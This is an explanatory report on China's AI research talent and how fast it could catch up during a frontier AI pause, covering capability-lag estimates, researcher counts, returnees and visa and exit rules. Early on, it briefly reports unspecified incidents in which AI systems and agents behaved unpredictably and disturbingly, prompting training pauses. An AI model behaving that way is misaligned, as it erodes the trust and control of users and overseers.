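# AI research talent and how fast China could advance during a frontier AI pause

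## Why a pause raises the question of China's research talent

In a frontier AI pause, developers stop training AI models more capable than the best existing ones. "Frontier" refers to the most advanced general-purpose models, in 2026 chiefly the large language models of American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Supporters of a pause want time for safety research and testing, and for governments to write rules. How much time they would get depends partly on who stays out. If one state keeps training while the others stop, its models will eventually overtake theirs, and the risks that motivated the pause will return. The others would then have a strong reason to resume training. A pause could therefore last much longer if the holdout state needed ten years to overtake them than if it needed eight months.

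How fast a holdout country can advance during a pause depends on how many good researchers it has, how much computing power they can use, and how much they can still learn from abroad.

### Where pause proposals stand

No frontier AI pause is in place, though talk of one grew during 2026. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". After a series of incidents in which AI systems behaved in unpredictable and disturbing ways, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all backed some kind of slowdown by October, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek report. Neither the Trump administration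 nor Beijing seemed willing to follow.

Individual companies have paused some training for short periods. OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks in August and paused training of its latest models again in late September, after new incidents with its agents. Anthropic suspended some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Each company was fixing its own problems, and the pauses did not bind anyone else. In late September, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported. Washington and Beijing agreed that month to hold a dialogue on AI, and the American side also announced a channel for AI incidents. Both governments have voiced concern about AI's risks, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), but that falls far short of agreeing to stop training.

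Any estimate of a holdout's speed depends on what the pause would look like. In the simplest version, every laboratory outside China stops training stronger models on the same day. Existing models stay in use and on sale, published research stays public, and export controls on chips stay as they are. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an essay in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, considers two milder cases. In one, American companies accept limits on their inputs, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research. In the other, they keep building but wait longer to release finished models. The essay concludes that input limits would shrink the US lead but probably not erase it, and that release delays might leave it intact. A full pause is harsher in one respect, because the frontier stands still and any steady progress by the holdout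 eventually closes the gap.

### Why China is the usual case

According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023. The closest models from elsewhere come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

China is also the standard argument against slowing down at all. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar", said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead", so that "every month counts". 80,000 Hours quotes him in *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast essay that sets out to rebut him. His argument assumes that China would refuse to slow down, and that it could keep up something like its present speed without the United States in front. Alvin Wang Graylin disputes the first assumption in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang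 Graylin*, where he calls it one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the two countries. 80,000 Hours disputes the second because Chinese laboratories rely on American chips and on copying American models. 80,000 Hours argues openly for caution, so its framing deserves some skepticism, but ChinaTalk reaches a similar view about China's dependence.

China's capacity to advance AI matters whatever Beijing intends, because anyone negotiating a pause will want to know what China could achieve by defecting.

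### How far behind Chinese models are

Evaluators usually express the gap in months, counting back from the best Chinese model to the date when the best American model was about as good. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI did this for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this comparison often stands in for the one between countries. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and also published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only hacking skills. Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry made a comparison of the same kind in October, which appears in Epoch AI's *Open-weight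 models*, an index of its work.

| Measured by | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese against US models, general capability | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight against closed models, general capability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subject areas | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
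| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month figure is the most likely to mislead, because it depends on a generous rule for when two models count as level. Edwards and Emberson used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. They resampled the benchmark results many times and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. When they required the open model's own score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The gap in points, which does not depend on the rule, averaged 8, with a 90%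 confidence interval of 7 to 11. In April, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days later, scored 159.4.

Epoch AI gives two reasons the true gap may be wider. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones, and the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models. The Chinese and open-weight categories also differ, since a closed model from Alibaba is Chinese but not open-weight.

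AISI's figure covers only hacking. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best models of February. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from the previous November. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and it warns against inferring anything about other capabilities. AISI did not try especially hard to get the best performance from the open models, so it may slightly underrate them. But it does not claim that open models will match the jump in hacking ability that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

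CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much the choice of test matters. DeepSeek's own figures put the model level with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI put the lag at eight months, using a list of tests that it fixed in advance and that included some nobody outside could have trained on. V4 Pro scored 97% against GPT-5.5's 100% on a public set of competition mathematics problems, but 44% against 78% on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, likewise finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models, by almost a factor of two. It also raises the possibility that poor hosting by third-party providers makes Chinese models look worse on private tests than they are. This is less of a concern for CAISI's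 results, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own cloud servers and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check the set-up.

Some observers think there is hardly a gap left. Stanford University's AI Index called it "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March, as reported in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026), but a percentage lead on a score can't be converted into months. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI in one evaluator's test of front-end coding and prompted the headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). That test covers only one kind of task. CAISI's preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3 had to base its cyber score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so that estimate is imprecise.

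However, a more recent Tom's Hardware article, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that China's lag could grow to nine months as Washington restricts the renting of chips abroad and American companies make their models harder to copy. The article is trade journalism and partly a projection.

The best-supported starting point is that China lags by six to eight months in general capability, since the shorter estimates come from lenient rules, public tests or single skills. One ChinaTalk writer would add about two months, because American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for a while and Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. That adjustment is a personal estimate, but if the paused frontier includes unreleased models, China would have a larger gap to close than public comparisons show.

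### Catching up and going on alone

China could need more or less than seven months to reach the paused frontier, even if it is seven months behind when the pause begins. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the newsletter writer scaling01, distinguishes how long ago the frontier was at the laggard's current level from how long the laggard will take to reach the frontier's current level. The second depends on the laggard's own resources, including its talent and the help it gets from its own AI systems. Since 2023 Chinese developers have roughly matched the frontier's speed, with the gap widening and narrowing but not opening for good. If they held that speed after a pause began, they would catch up in about six to eight months. That assumption is doubtful because Chinese laboratories have much less computing power than American ones and have had somebody to follow.

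AI developers gain a good deal from following a leader, which ChinaTalk calls "drafting", after the cyclist who saves effort by riding behind another. The best-known method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Followers can also buy the same training material months later at a fraction of the price, and they can focus on techniques that others have already shown to work. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the difference in computing power alone should put China about 13 months behind and that distillation recovers about half of that, according to ChinaTalk. Evidence on distillation is thin, so the share it recovers is a rough estimate.

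Most of these benefits would survive the catch-up phase, when the holdout is still behind the paused frontier. It could keep querying the stronger models if their owners kept selling access, although it would have less to learn from them as it got closer. The solo phase begins once the holdout passes the paused frontier. It then has no stronger model to copy, and no competitor has shown which of many plausible ideas are worth funding. The holdout's researchers have to choose which ideas to test and pay for the ones that fail.

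That change matters because it may alter which input runs short. AI research draws on four main ones:

- Researchers think up methods, decide which to test and interpret the results.
- Experiment compute is the computing power they use to try ideas out, mostly on a smaller scale than a finished model.
- Training compute goes into the large final run that produces the model itself.
- Data includes text and code, and increasingly also practice tasks on which a model can improve by trial and error.

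Economists call an input the binding constraint if a little more of it would speed progress more than a little more of any other. In a bakery with five bakers and one small oven, the oven is the binding constraint. A sixth baker would add almost no bread, because dough is already waiting to be baked, while a second oven could nearly double the output. If the bakery had six ovens, the bakers would become the constraint. The constraint also depends on the kind of work. Copying a neighbour's loaf takes mainly oven time, but inventing a new one takes both somebody with good ideas and enough oven time for the batches that fail.

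In the catch-up phase, a Chinese laboratory would mostly be copying, and extra computing power for training would probably help it most. In the solo phase, it would need both more from its researchers and more computing power for experiments, and it is not obvious which would run out first. China is short of chips but seems much better supplied with researchers. More than half of the world's top AI researchers, according to 80,000 Hours, took their first degree there, and a growing share of them stay to work.

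## How many AI researchers China has and how good they are

Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so estimates of how many China has start from the names on published papers. The largest recent study of this kind is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. They traced people who had a paper at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Of those traced, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. In 2022, the shares were 27% in China and 46% in the United States.

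Talent studies count NeurIPS authors as top-tier researchers. The conference accepted between a fifth and a quarter of submissions in 2019 and 2022, so an accepted paper is reasonable evidence of research ability, though it is much weaker evidence that somebody can help build a frontier model.

### How the Carnegie study counts

The 5,823 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 had 25,677 authors. Ma and Yang traced the careers of 10,280 of them (40%) from first degree to current employer. They used the career histories that researchers enter on OpenReview, the conference's submission website. Ma and Yang processed these histories with AI coding tools and had people check the results, according to Stan (2026) in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*.

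Origin here means the country where a researcher earned their first degree. Someone who grew up in Shanghai and went to college in Boston counts as American, and a Korean who went to college in Beijing counts as Chinese. In the 2025 group, 57% were of Chinese origin, up from 46% in 2022, and 13% were of American origin.

Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* explains that "workplace" means the country where a person worked in the year after the conference, so the 2025 shares describe jobs held in 2026. The study follows the rules of earlier editions by MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* lists an employee's country separately from the country of the employer's headquarters, so a Microsoft researcher in Beijing counts as working in China. Doctoral students count toward the country where they study.

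The shares convert into rough numbers of people if the sample is representative. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives them to one decimal place:

- China, 2025: 40.6% of 25,677 authors is about 10,400 people.
- United States, 2025: 34.2% of 25,677 is about 8,800.
- China, 2022: 27.1% of 9,617 authors is about 2,600.
- United States, 2022: 46.4% of 9,617 is about 4,500.

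The American group roughly doubled in three years while the Chinese group quadrupled. The number of top-tier researchers working in the United States rose, but the country's share fell because the conference grew faster than the American research community.

About 97% of the traced researchers working in China took their first degree there, compared with 34% of those working in the United States. China's pool of researchers therefore depends almost entirely on its own universities and on how many of their graduates stay or return.

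### How far to trust the sample

In a random sample of 10,280 names, chance would rarely move either share by more than a percentage point. But Ma and Yang's sample depends on which authors keep a full profile on OpenReview. The Hindustan Times points out that it also contains too many people from universities and too few from companies. Ma and Yang think this distorts the trend for Europe but not the trends for China and the United States.

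A fairly small skew among the authors missing from the sample would erase China's lead. The sample has about 660 more people working in China than in the United States, but it leaves out another 15,400 authors. If the US share of those authors were a little over four percentage points higher than China's, the two countries would be level. That is possible, because American companies publish far more AI research than Chinese ones, and the sample undercounts company researchers. The same undercount may explain part of Google's fall from first place among workplaces in 2022, a position Peking University now holds.

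The Economist separately analysed more than 4,000 authors from the same conference. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*, a Vietnamese news article, reports that this analysis put the Chinese-origin share at 51%, six points below Carnegie's figure. Random error is unlikely to produce a gap that large in samples of this size, so most of it probably comes from differences in which authors were included or how they were coded. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, which also draws on The Economist, puts the share of top researchers based in China at around 37%.

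*From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of missing profiles by counting the institutions named on every accepted paper from 2025, which doesn't require career histories. It identifies Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three main hubs. China's strength at NeurIPS is therefore real, and China probably has more top-tier researchers than the United States, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

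### The earlier editions

MacroPolo's editions used much smaller samples because its staff looked up each author by hand, on LinkedIn and personal websites. They sampled 175 papers with 675 authors for 2019 and 186 papers with 867 authors for 2022. Both samples had a margin of error of seven percentage points.

| Conference year and study | Authors traced | Working in US | Working in China | First degree from China |
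|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, MacroPolo | 675 | 59% | 11% | 29% |
| 2022, MacroPolo | 867 | 42% | 28% | 47% |
| 2022, Carnegie | 3,153 | 46% | 27% | 46% |
| 2025, Carnegie | 10,280 | 34% | 41% | 57% |

The table has two rows for 2022 because Carnegie's publications give different figures. The commentary *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) quotes MacroPolo's original shares, 42% for the United States and 28% for China. Ma and Yang give 46% and 27%. Their figures rest on 3,153 of that year's 9,617 authors, more than three times MacroPolo's sample, so they seem to have redone the year with their new method. Both differences are well within the margin of error of the older sample.

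Carnegie's 2022 row is the better baseline for measuring change to 2025, because the same people appear to have produced both rows using the same method. Comparisons with 2019 are rougher, but China's rise from 11% to 41% is far too large for a seven-point margin to explain, and its share rose at every step.

### Why total headcounts disagree

NeurIPS authors are a small part of the field, and wider counts give very different totals. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that the Chinese data company Dongbi and an office of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization counted about 52,000 AI researchers in China and 63,000 in the United States for 2015 to 2024.

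China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined, City AM reports, citing data from Digital Science, a research technology company. The company's chief executive, Daniel Hook, wrote a report in July 2025 using its publications database, Dimensions. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025), the company's announcement of the report, puts the number of active AI researchers in China at 30,000. Newer figures from the company are 51,000 for China and 14,000 for the United States, according to *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

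A third count, in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), puts the number of "AI authors and inventors" in the United States at 220,520, almost sixteen times Digital Science's American figure. It comes from a dataset by the company Zeki, which covers people who release datasets and models as well as those who write papers. The dataset leaves out China, and comparing its American count with a Chinese figure from another source would give a meaningless ratio.

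| Count | China | United States | Who counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Endowment, scaled up | 10,400 | 8,800 | Authors at one selective conference in 2025 |
| Dongbi | 52,000 | 63,000 | Authors of selected papers, 2015 to 2024 |
| Digital Science, latest | 51,000 | 14,000 | Active AI researchers in a broad database |
| Stanford HAI, from Zeki | Not covered | 220,520 | Authors, inventors and developers |

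The counts differ partly because the sources define an AI paper differently. Dongbi used its own quality criteria to select 96,961 papers from the whole decade, including 14,786 from 2024. Digital Science found about 60,000 AI publications in 2024, and the AI Index, which uses software to sort papers into AI topics, found about 258,000. Dongbi's selection is the strictest, and the only one in which the United States is ahead of China.

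Dongbi's totals also almost certainly include people who published at some point in the decade and may since have stopped. The totals for China and the United States add up to 115,000 people. If all of them had published in 2024, that year's selected papers would have needed an average of nearly eight authors each from the two countries who appeared on no other paper. This cumulative count favours the United States, which had a large research community in 2015, when China had fewer than 10,000 AI researchers. Digital Science counts active researchers, which favours the country that has grown most recently.

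Digital Science's count of AI researchers in China rose by 70% in just over a year, from 30,000 to 51,000. China's research workforce is growing quickly, but part of the increase probably comes from a change in what the company counted.

A holdout state could only use people who are working now, so Digital Science's count of active researchers is more relevant to a pause. But it doesn't filter strongly for quality, and China's lead shrinks under stricter filters. China has 3.6 active researchers for every American one in Digital Science's latest figures, but only about 1.2 at NeurIPS.

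The United States still led among the most elite AI researchers in MacroPolo's latest data, which covered all 955 people whose papers NeurIPS 2022 chose for oral presentation, roughly the top 2% of the field. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (MacroPolo, 2023) describes the United States as by far the leading place of work for this group. MacroPolo's earlier analysis of the 2018 conference (2019) found that Chinese-born researchers did about 9% of the most elite work but about a quarter of the work in the wider upper tier. China has gained a lot of ground since then, possibly at the very top too. Carnegie's 41% can't show whether it has gained at the very top, because that figure counts every author equally.

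Counting researchers by location also overstates how many China could draw on if it stayed out of a pause. Dongbi found 714 Microsoft AI researchers in China, 29% of the company's total. If an American pause applied to Microsoft worldwide, those researchers could not work on stronger models unless they changed employers. Many might move to Chinese companies, which would be hiring, but that would take time.

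### Citations

Citations are the usual way to compare research quality across countries. In Dongbi's data, American institutions had 35,117 papers with 2.28 million citations, or about 65 per paper, while Chinese institutions had 31,694 papers with 949,000 citations, or about 30 per paper.

This comparison is unfair to China because its output grew later, so its papers are younger on average and have had less time to collect citations. The gap is also much smaller among companies, whose papers averaged 63 citations in the United States and 55 in China. Companies build nearly all frontier models, so the comparison between companies is more relevant to a pause than the one that includes universities. American companies did publish more over the decade, with 10,330 papers to Chinese companies' 5,748.

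Stanford HAI avoids most of the age problem by taking the 100 most-cited AI papers from each year separately. American institutions contributed to 64 of the top 100 papers from 2021 and Chinese institutions to 33. For 2024 the numbers were 46 and 41, so the two countries are close to even in producing widely used individual results. Joint papers count for both countries.

Total citations, by contrast, can overstate China's strength. Ellis reports that China receives more than 40% of the world's citations to AI research, but this partly reflects how much it publishes. MacroPolo used conference papers instead of citations for this reason. It found that citation studies give China a much larger share of the field when they use very large sets of papers and low thresholds. It also warned of "citation cartels", whose members cite one another to raise their scores.

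### Students and publication incentives

China's researchers are also younger. Digital Science classes 47% of them as students, compared with 30% in Western countries, according to VnEconomy. If those proportions hold for the company's latest headcounts, China would still have about 27,000 researchers who have finished their studies, compared with about 10,000 in the United States.

Excluding students could also turn China's lead in top-tier researchers at NeurIPS into a U.S. lead. If 47% of the authors in China and 30% of those in the United States were students, China would have about 5,500 non-student authors and the United States about 6,100. These figures are only illustrative, because students write a large share of the conference's papers everywhere and the true proportions may differ.

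Counting students overstates how much research experience China has today, but this matters less in a long pause. A second-year doctoral student at the start of a pause could be a working researcher three years later, possibly before the solo phase was far along. Students also do research, and Chinese laboratories hire many of their staff straight from university.

Incentives to publish probably inflate the Chinese figures too. Chinese universities have long tied promotion and bonuses to published papers, though in 2020 the government told them to rely less on paper counts. These rewards encourage researchers to split results into several papers or add colleagues as co-authors. The effect should be stronger in broad databases such as Digital Science's than at NeurIPS, where reviewers reject most submissions. There may still be some effect at NeurIPS, which had 3.6 distinct authors per accepted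 paper in 2022 and 4.4 in 2025, so being listed as an author may mean a little less than it did.

American researchers respond to incentives too. A paper at a leading conference helps a student get a job at a large technology company, so ambitious students in both countries aim for the same few conferences. Chinese researchers' extra incentive is a reason to discount China's numbers somewhat, but it can't explain why they rose fourfold in three years while the government was trying to weaken that incentive.

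### What the closed laboratories leave out

The most serious gap in the data understates US research talent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how they build their best models, and people who join leading companies tend to publish less than those who stay in universities. Somebody who spent 2025 improving the training of an unreleased model at OpenAI may have published no papers that year, and would then be missing from a count of NeurIPS authors.

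Companies build most notable AI models but write few of the most-cited AI papers, according to Stanford HAI's figures. They accounted for 19 of the 100 most-cited papers from 2022 and six of those from 2024. Of the 95 notable models that Epoch AI recorded for 2025, companies built 87 and universities working alone built one. The same list has 50 models from the United States and 30 from China.

Chinese companies keep secrets too, but several publish detailed technical reports with their open-weight models, which makes their researchers easier to identify. Any count based on papers will therefore tend to understate the strength of the American side among people who work on frontier models, where the comparison matters most. The size of this bias can't be estimated from the data.

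### Experience with large training runs

A conference paper shows that its authors had an idea and tested it well enough to convince reviewers. NeurIPS papers cover a broad range of work, including theory, efficiency and adapting existing models, and much of it takes only a few chips. Computer vision also makes up a large part of China's output. Dongbi found that China published 41% more vision papers than the United States, and much of that work has little to do with training a large language model.

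Training a frontier model takes other skills. A single run can occupy thousands of chips for more than 100 days. Before it starts, the team has to decide what data to use and judge from small experiments which changes will still help at full size. During the run, chips fail and training can become unstable, and engineers have to find the cause while expensive hardware sits idle. People learn most of this by doing it, and their employers have good reason not to publish what they learn.

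Far fewer people have this experience than publish at NeurIPS. OpenAI's document on the safety testing of o1, a 2024 model, lists 265 authors, about 1% of the number at NeurIPS 2025. Not all of them worked on training, and other companies have their own teams, but probably thousands of people worldwide at most have this experience.

Publication records are a poor way to find capable AI researchers. *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base*, by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston for Stanford HAI, compares the citation counts of OpenAI's o1 authors with those of contributors to DeepSeek's main papers. The average o1 author had 4,403 citations, about four times the DeepSeek average, because a few famous researchers pulled the figure up. The medians were much closer, at 338 for OpenAI and 249 for DeepSeek, so half of the people behind o1, one of the most important models of 2024, had quite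 ordinary academic records.

China clearly has some people with experience training advanced models, since several of its companies train models that trail the frontier by months. American laboratories probably have more such people, who have worked on larger training runs, because they have had more computing power to practise with. A pause would stop the American laboratories from gaining experience with stronger models, while Chinese teams would gain more experience with each new model they trained.

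## How China trains, keeps and wins back researchers

China keeps most of the AI researchers it educates. Among NeurIPS 2025 authors with a Chinese first degree, 69% worked in China, up from 57% in 2022, according to the Carnegie Endowment. That share can rise because fewer graduates leave or because more come back. The difference matters for a pause because returnees, unlike researchers who never left, may know how foreign laboratories train their models.

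### From first degree to first job

China's advantage starts with its undergraduates. In The Economist's sample of NeurIPS 2025 authors, nine of the ten universities where the most authors earned their first degree were in China. Tsinghua University in Beijing accounted for 4% of the authors, compared with 1% for MIT, the leading American university.

Many of these people used to go abroad for graduate school, but by 2025 about three-fifths continued their studies in China. A careers officer at Tsinghua told the Financial Times in April 2026 that about 20% of its engineering graduates apply for American doctorates, down from about 50%. This is one official's estimate for one university, and not every applicant goes, but it fits the wider trend.

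| Step | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate study in China, among those with a Chinese first degree | Not available | About 60% (2025) | The Economist |
| Work in China, among those with a Chinese first degree | 57% (2022) | 69% (2025) | Carnegie Endowment |
| Return to China, among Chinese authors with a foreign graduate degree | 12% (2019) | 28% (2025) | The Economist |
| Move to China by 2025, among Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions in 2019 | Not available | 10% | Sheehan and Zhuang |

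China's gains come mostly from researchers who stayed in China for graduate school. Of every 100 authors with a Chinese first degree in 2025, about 60 went to graduate school in China and 40 abroad. At a return rate of 28%, 11 of those 40 came back. The Economist found that 68 of the 100 worked in China, so the other 57 must have come from the 60 who stayed. If the return rate had remained at its 2019 level of 12%, about five would have come back and 62 of the 100 would still have worked in China, compared with about a third in 2019.

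The calculation suggests that returnees make up about one in six Chinese-origin researchers in China, though it uses rounded figures and leaves out authors without a graduate degree. China's supply of new researchers therefore depends little on access to foreign universities, and a pause abroad would not interrupt it.

Surveys differ on whether Chinese doctoral students abroad plan to return home. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, cites a US government census of people who earned American research doctorates in the year to June 2024. Four in five of the 6,700 Chinese nationals among them intended to stay in the United States. Mint also cites a 2025 LinkedIn survey of more than 1,000 Chinese doctoral students abroad, in which 59% planned to go home after graduating, up from 38% a year earlier. The census is the better source because it is meant to cover everyone who finishes an American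 doctorate. But it predates the visa restrictions of 2025, so it may overstate how many would stay now. Both surveys cover all subjects, not just AI.

### Established researchers mostly stay abroad

The best evidence on researchers already working in the United States is a follow-up study that Sheehan and Zhuang published in December 2025. They looked up where the 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in MacroPolo's sample of 675 NeurIPS 2019 authors worked six years later. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had moved to other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or working as postdoctoral researchers.

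Ten of the 100 people moved to China in six years, an average of about 1.7% a year. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%. Even 18% would be low for a period that included pandemic travel bans, long visa delays and a series of prosecutions of Chinese scientists, many of which failed.

The Economist's 28% is higher partly because it includes researchers who studied in countries other than the United States, and some who had gone home before 2019. It also leaves out people who stopped publishing when they joined closed American laboratories, which makes the return rate look higher than it is. Sheehan and Zhuang avoided this problem by following the same people whether or not they still published. However, their follow-up can't show what more recent graduates will do, and it ended before Chinese companies' 2026 recruiting drive.

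Press reports that more than 30 senior AI researchers returned to China within a year are consistent with such a low rate. If 1.7% of the roughly 3,700 Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors in the United States moved to China each year, about 60 would go. The reports also rely on headhunters, who notice people who move more than people who stay and profit from the impression that everybody is moving. Allen Sun, a headhunter in Beijing, told Mint that he booked a trip to Menlo Park as soon as Meta announced in April that it would lay off 10% of its staff.

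Three of the best-known recent returnees took senior or specialist jobs at large Chinese companies:

- Wu Yonghui, a former vice president of research at Google who helped develop its Gemini models, heads research at ByteDance's AI arm.
- Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, is chief AI scientist at Tencent.
- Zhou Hao left Google DeepMind for Alibaba, where he joined the team behind the Qwen models.

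### What the 30 to 1 ratio counts

The Carnegie Endowment also gives a ratio of 30 to 1 for talent flows between the United States and China. According to the summary of *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (Straits Times, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times), for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States, only one in China "made the opposite journey". This could be misread to mean that one Chinese researcher goes home for every 30 who stay.

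The ratio compares Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States with US-origin researchers working in China, roughly 1,480 people against about 50 in the Carnegie Endowment's sample. It does not measure how many researchers return to China. A researcher who took a first degree at Tsinghua and a doctorate at Stanford, then went back to Beijing, is counted on neither side. If 150 of the 1,480 went home, one in ten would have returned, but the ratio would only fall from 30 to 27.

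Origin means the country of the first degree, so the 50 or so "US-origin" researchers in China probably include some Chinese citizens who went to college in America. The 2022 ratio of 46 to 1 still shows how few people with an American first degree work in China, even though China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers them large grants.

The study's "net loss" of 1,729 researchers for China in 2025 is a cumulative figure, not the number who left that year. Allowing for rounding, it is the difference between how many people in the sample took their first degree in China and how many work there. It therefore covers everyone in the sample who left over the years and has not come back, minus the foreigners who came to China.

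### Pay and working conditions

Pay is probably still a strong reason for most people to stay in America. According to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), a Greek news report, Damien Ma, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, said that Chinese pay had come fairly close to Silicon Valley's. Mint reports that American companies still generally pay much more and offer a better work-life balance. Both can be true if Chinese companies compete hard for a small number of people. Some of Sun's clients let him match or beat a recruit's American salary, and the money goes further in China because living costs are lower. Stan notes that Chinese AI and chip companies have also been giving their engineers shares to keep them.

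China's national and local governments also offer money. The Qiming Plan, a national recruitment programme, offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. Shenzhen advertises tax breaks and subsidies worth more than $700,000 for qualified returnees, and Shanghai's Pudong district offers up to about $14.7 million in project funding for top young scientists. These are advertised maximums, and few returnees will get close to them.

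Returnees told The Economist that good jobs, interesting work and being near their families made up for fierce competition and long hours. Some still thought America had the better research environment. Others have said that being Chinese made it harder for them to rise to leadership positions in the United States.

### American visa rules

The US government has made it harder for Chinese researchers to enter the country and less certain that they can stay. For years it has refused visas to some graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions involved in China's "military-civil fusion", a policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. The Trump administration has also begun revoking the visas of students with links to the Chinese government, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The administration added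 a $100,000 fee for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled foreign workers, and later proposed a fee of $103,265 for new H-1B visas.

Universities have turned students away too. Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to Chinese institutions. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

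In The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), Helen Toner of Georgetown University called a wider crackdown on Chinese talent "a real threat to US companies' edge in AI". So far the effect seems strongest on people who have not yet moved to the United States. Among researchers already working there, the share with a Chinese first degree rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025.

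### China's exit controls

Beijing has tightened its rules to keep researchers in the country. In March 2025 it advised AI executives not to travel to the United States because they might leak data, lose technology or receive job offers, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. By May 2026 some leading staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval for any trip abroad. Officials choose these people by their importance to the country and not simply by rank or employer, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. In September officials extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026),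 a Ukrainian summary of a later Bloomberg story. Both Bloomberg stories rely on anonymous sources, and nobody outside the government seems to know how many people the restrictions cover.

State Council Order No. 841, a published regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026, lets the authorities stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have broken technology export rules in a way that may endanger national, industrial or technological security. The order sets no time limit for these bans, according to The National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans*. The limit of six months to three years reported in the news applies to people who acted illegally abroad, and it runs from the day they return. For security reasons, officials may also choose not to tell people they have been banned from leaving, according to ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving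 The Country Over National Security* (2026).

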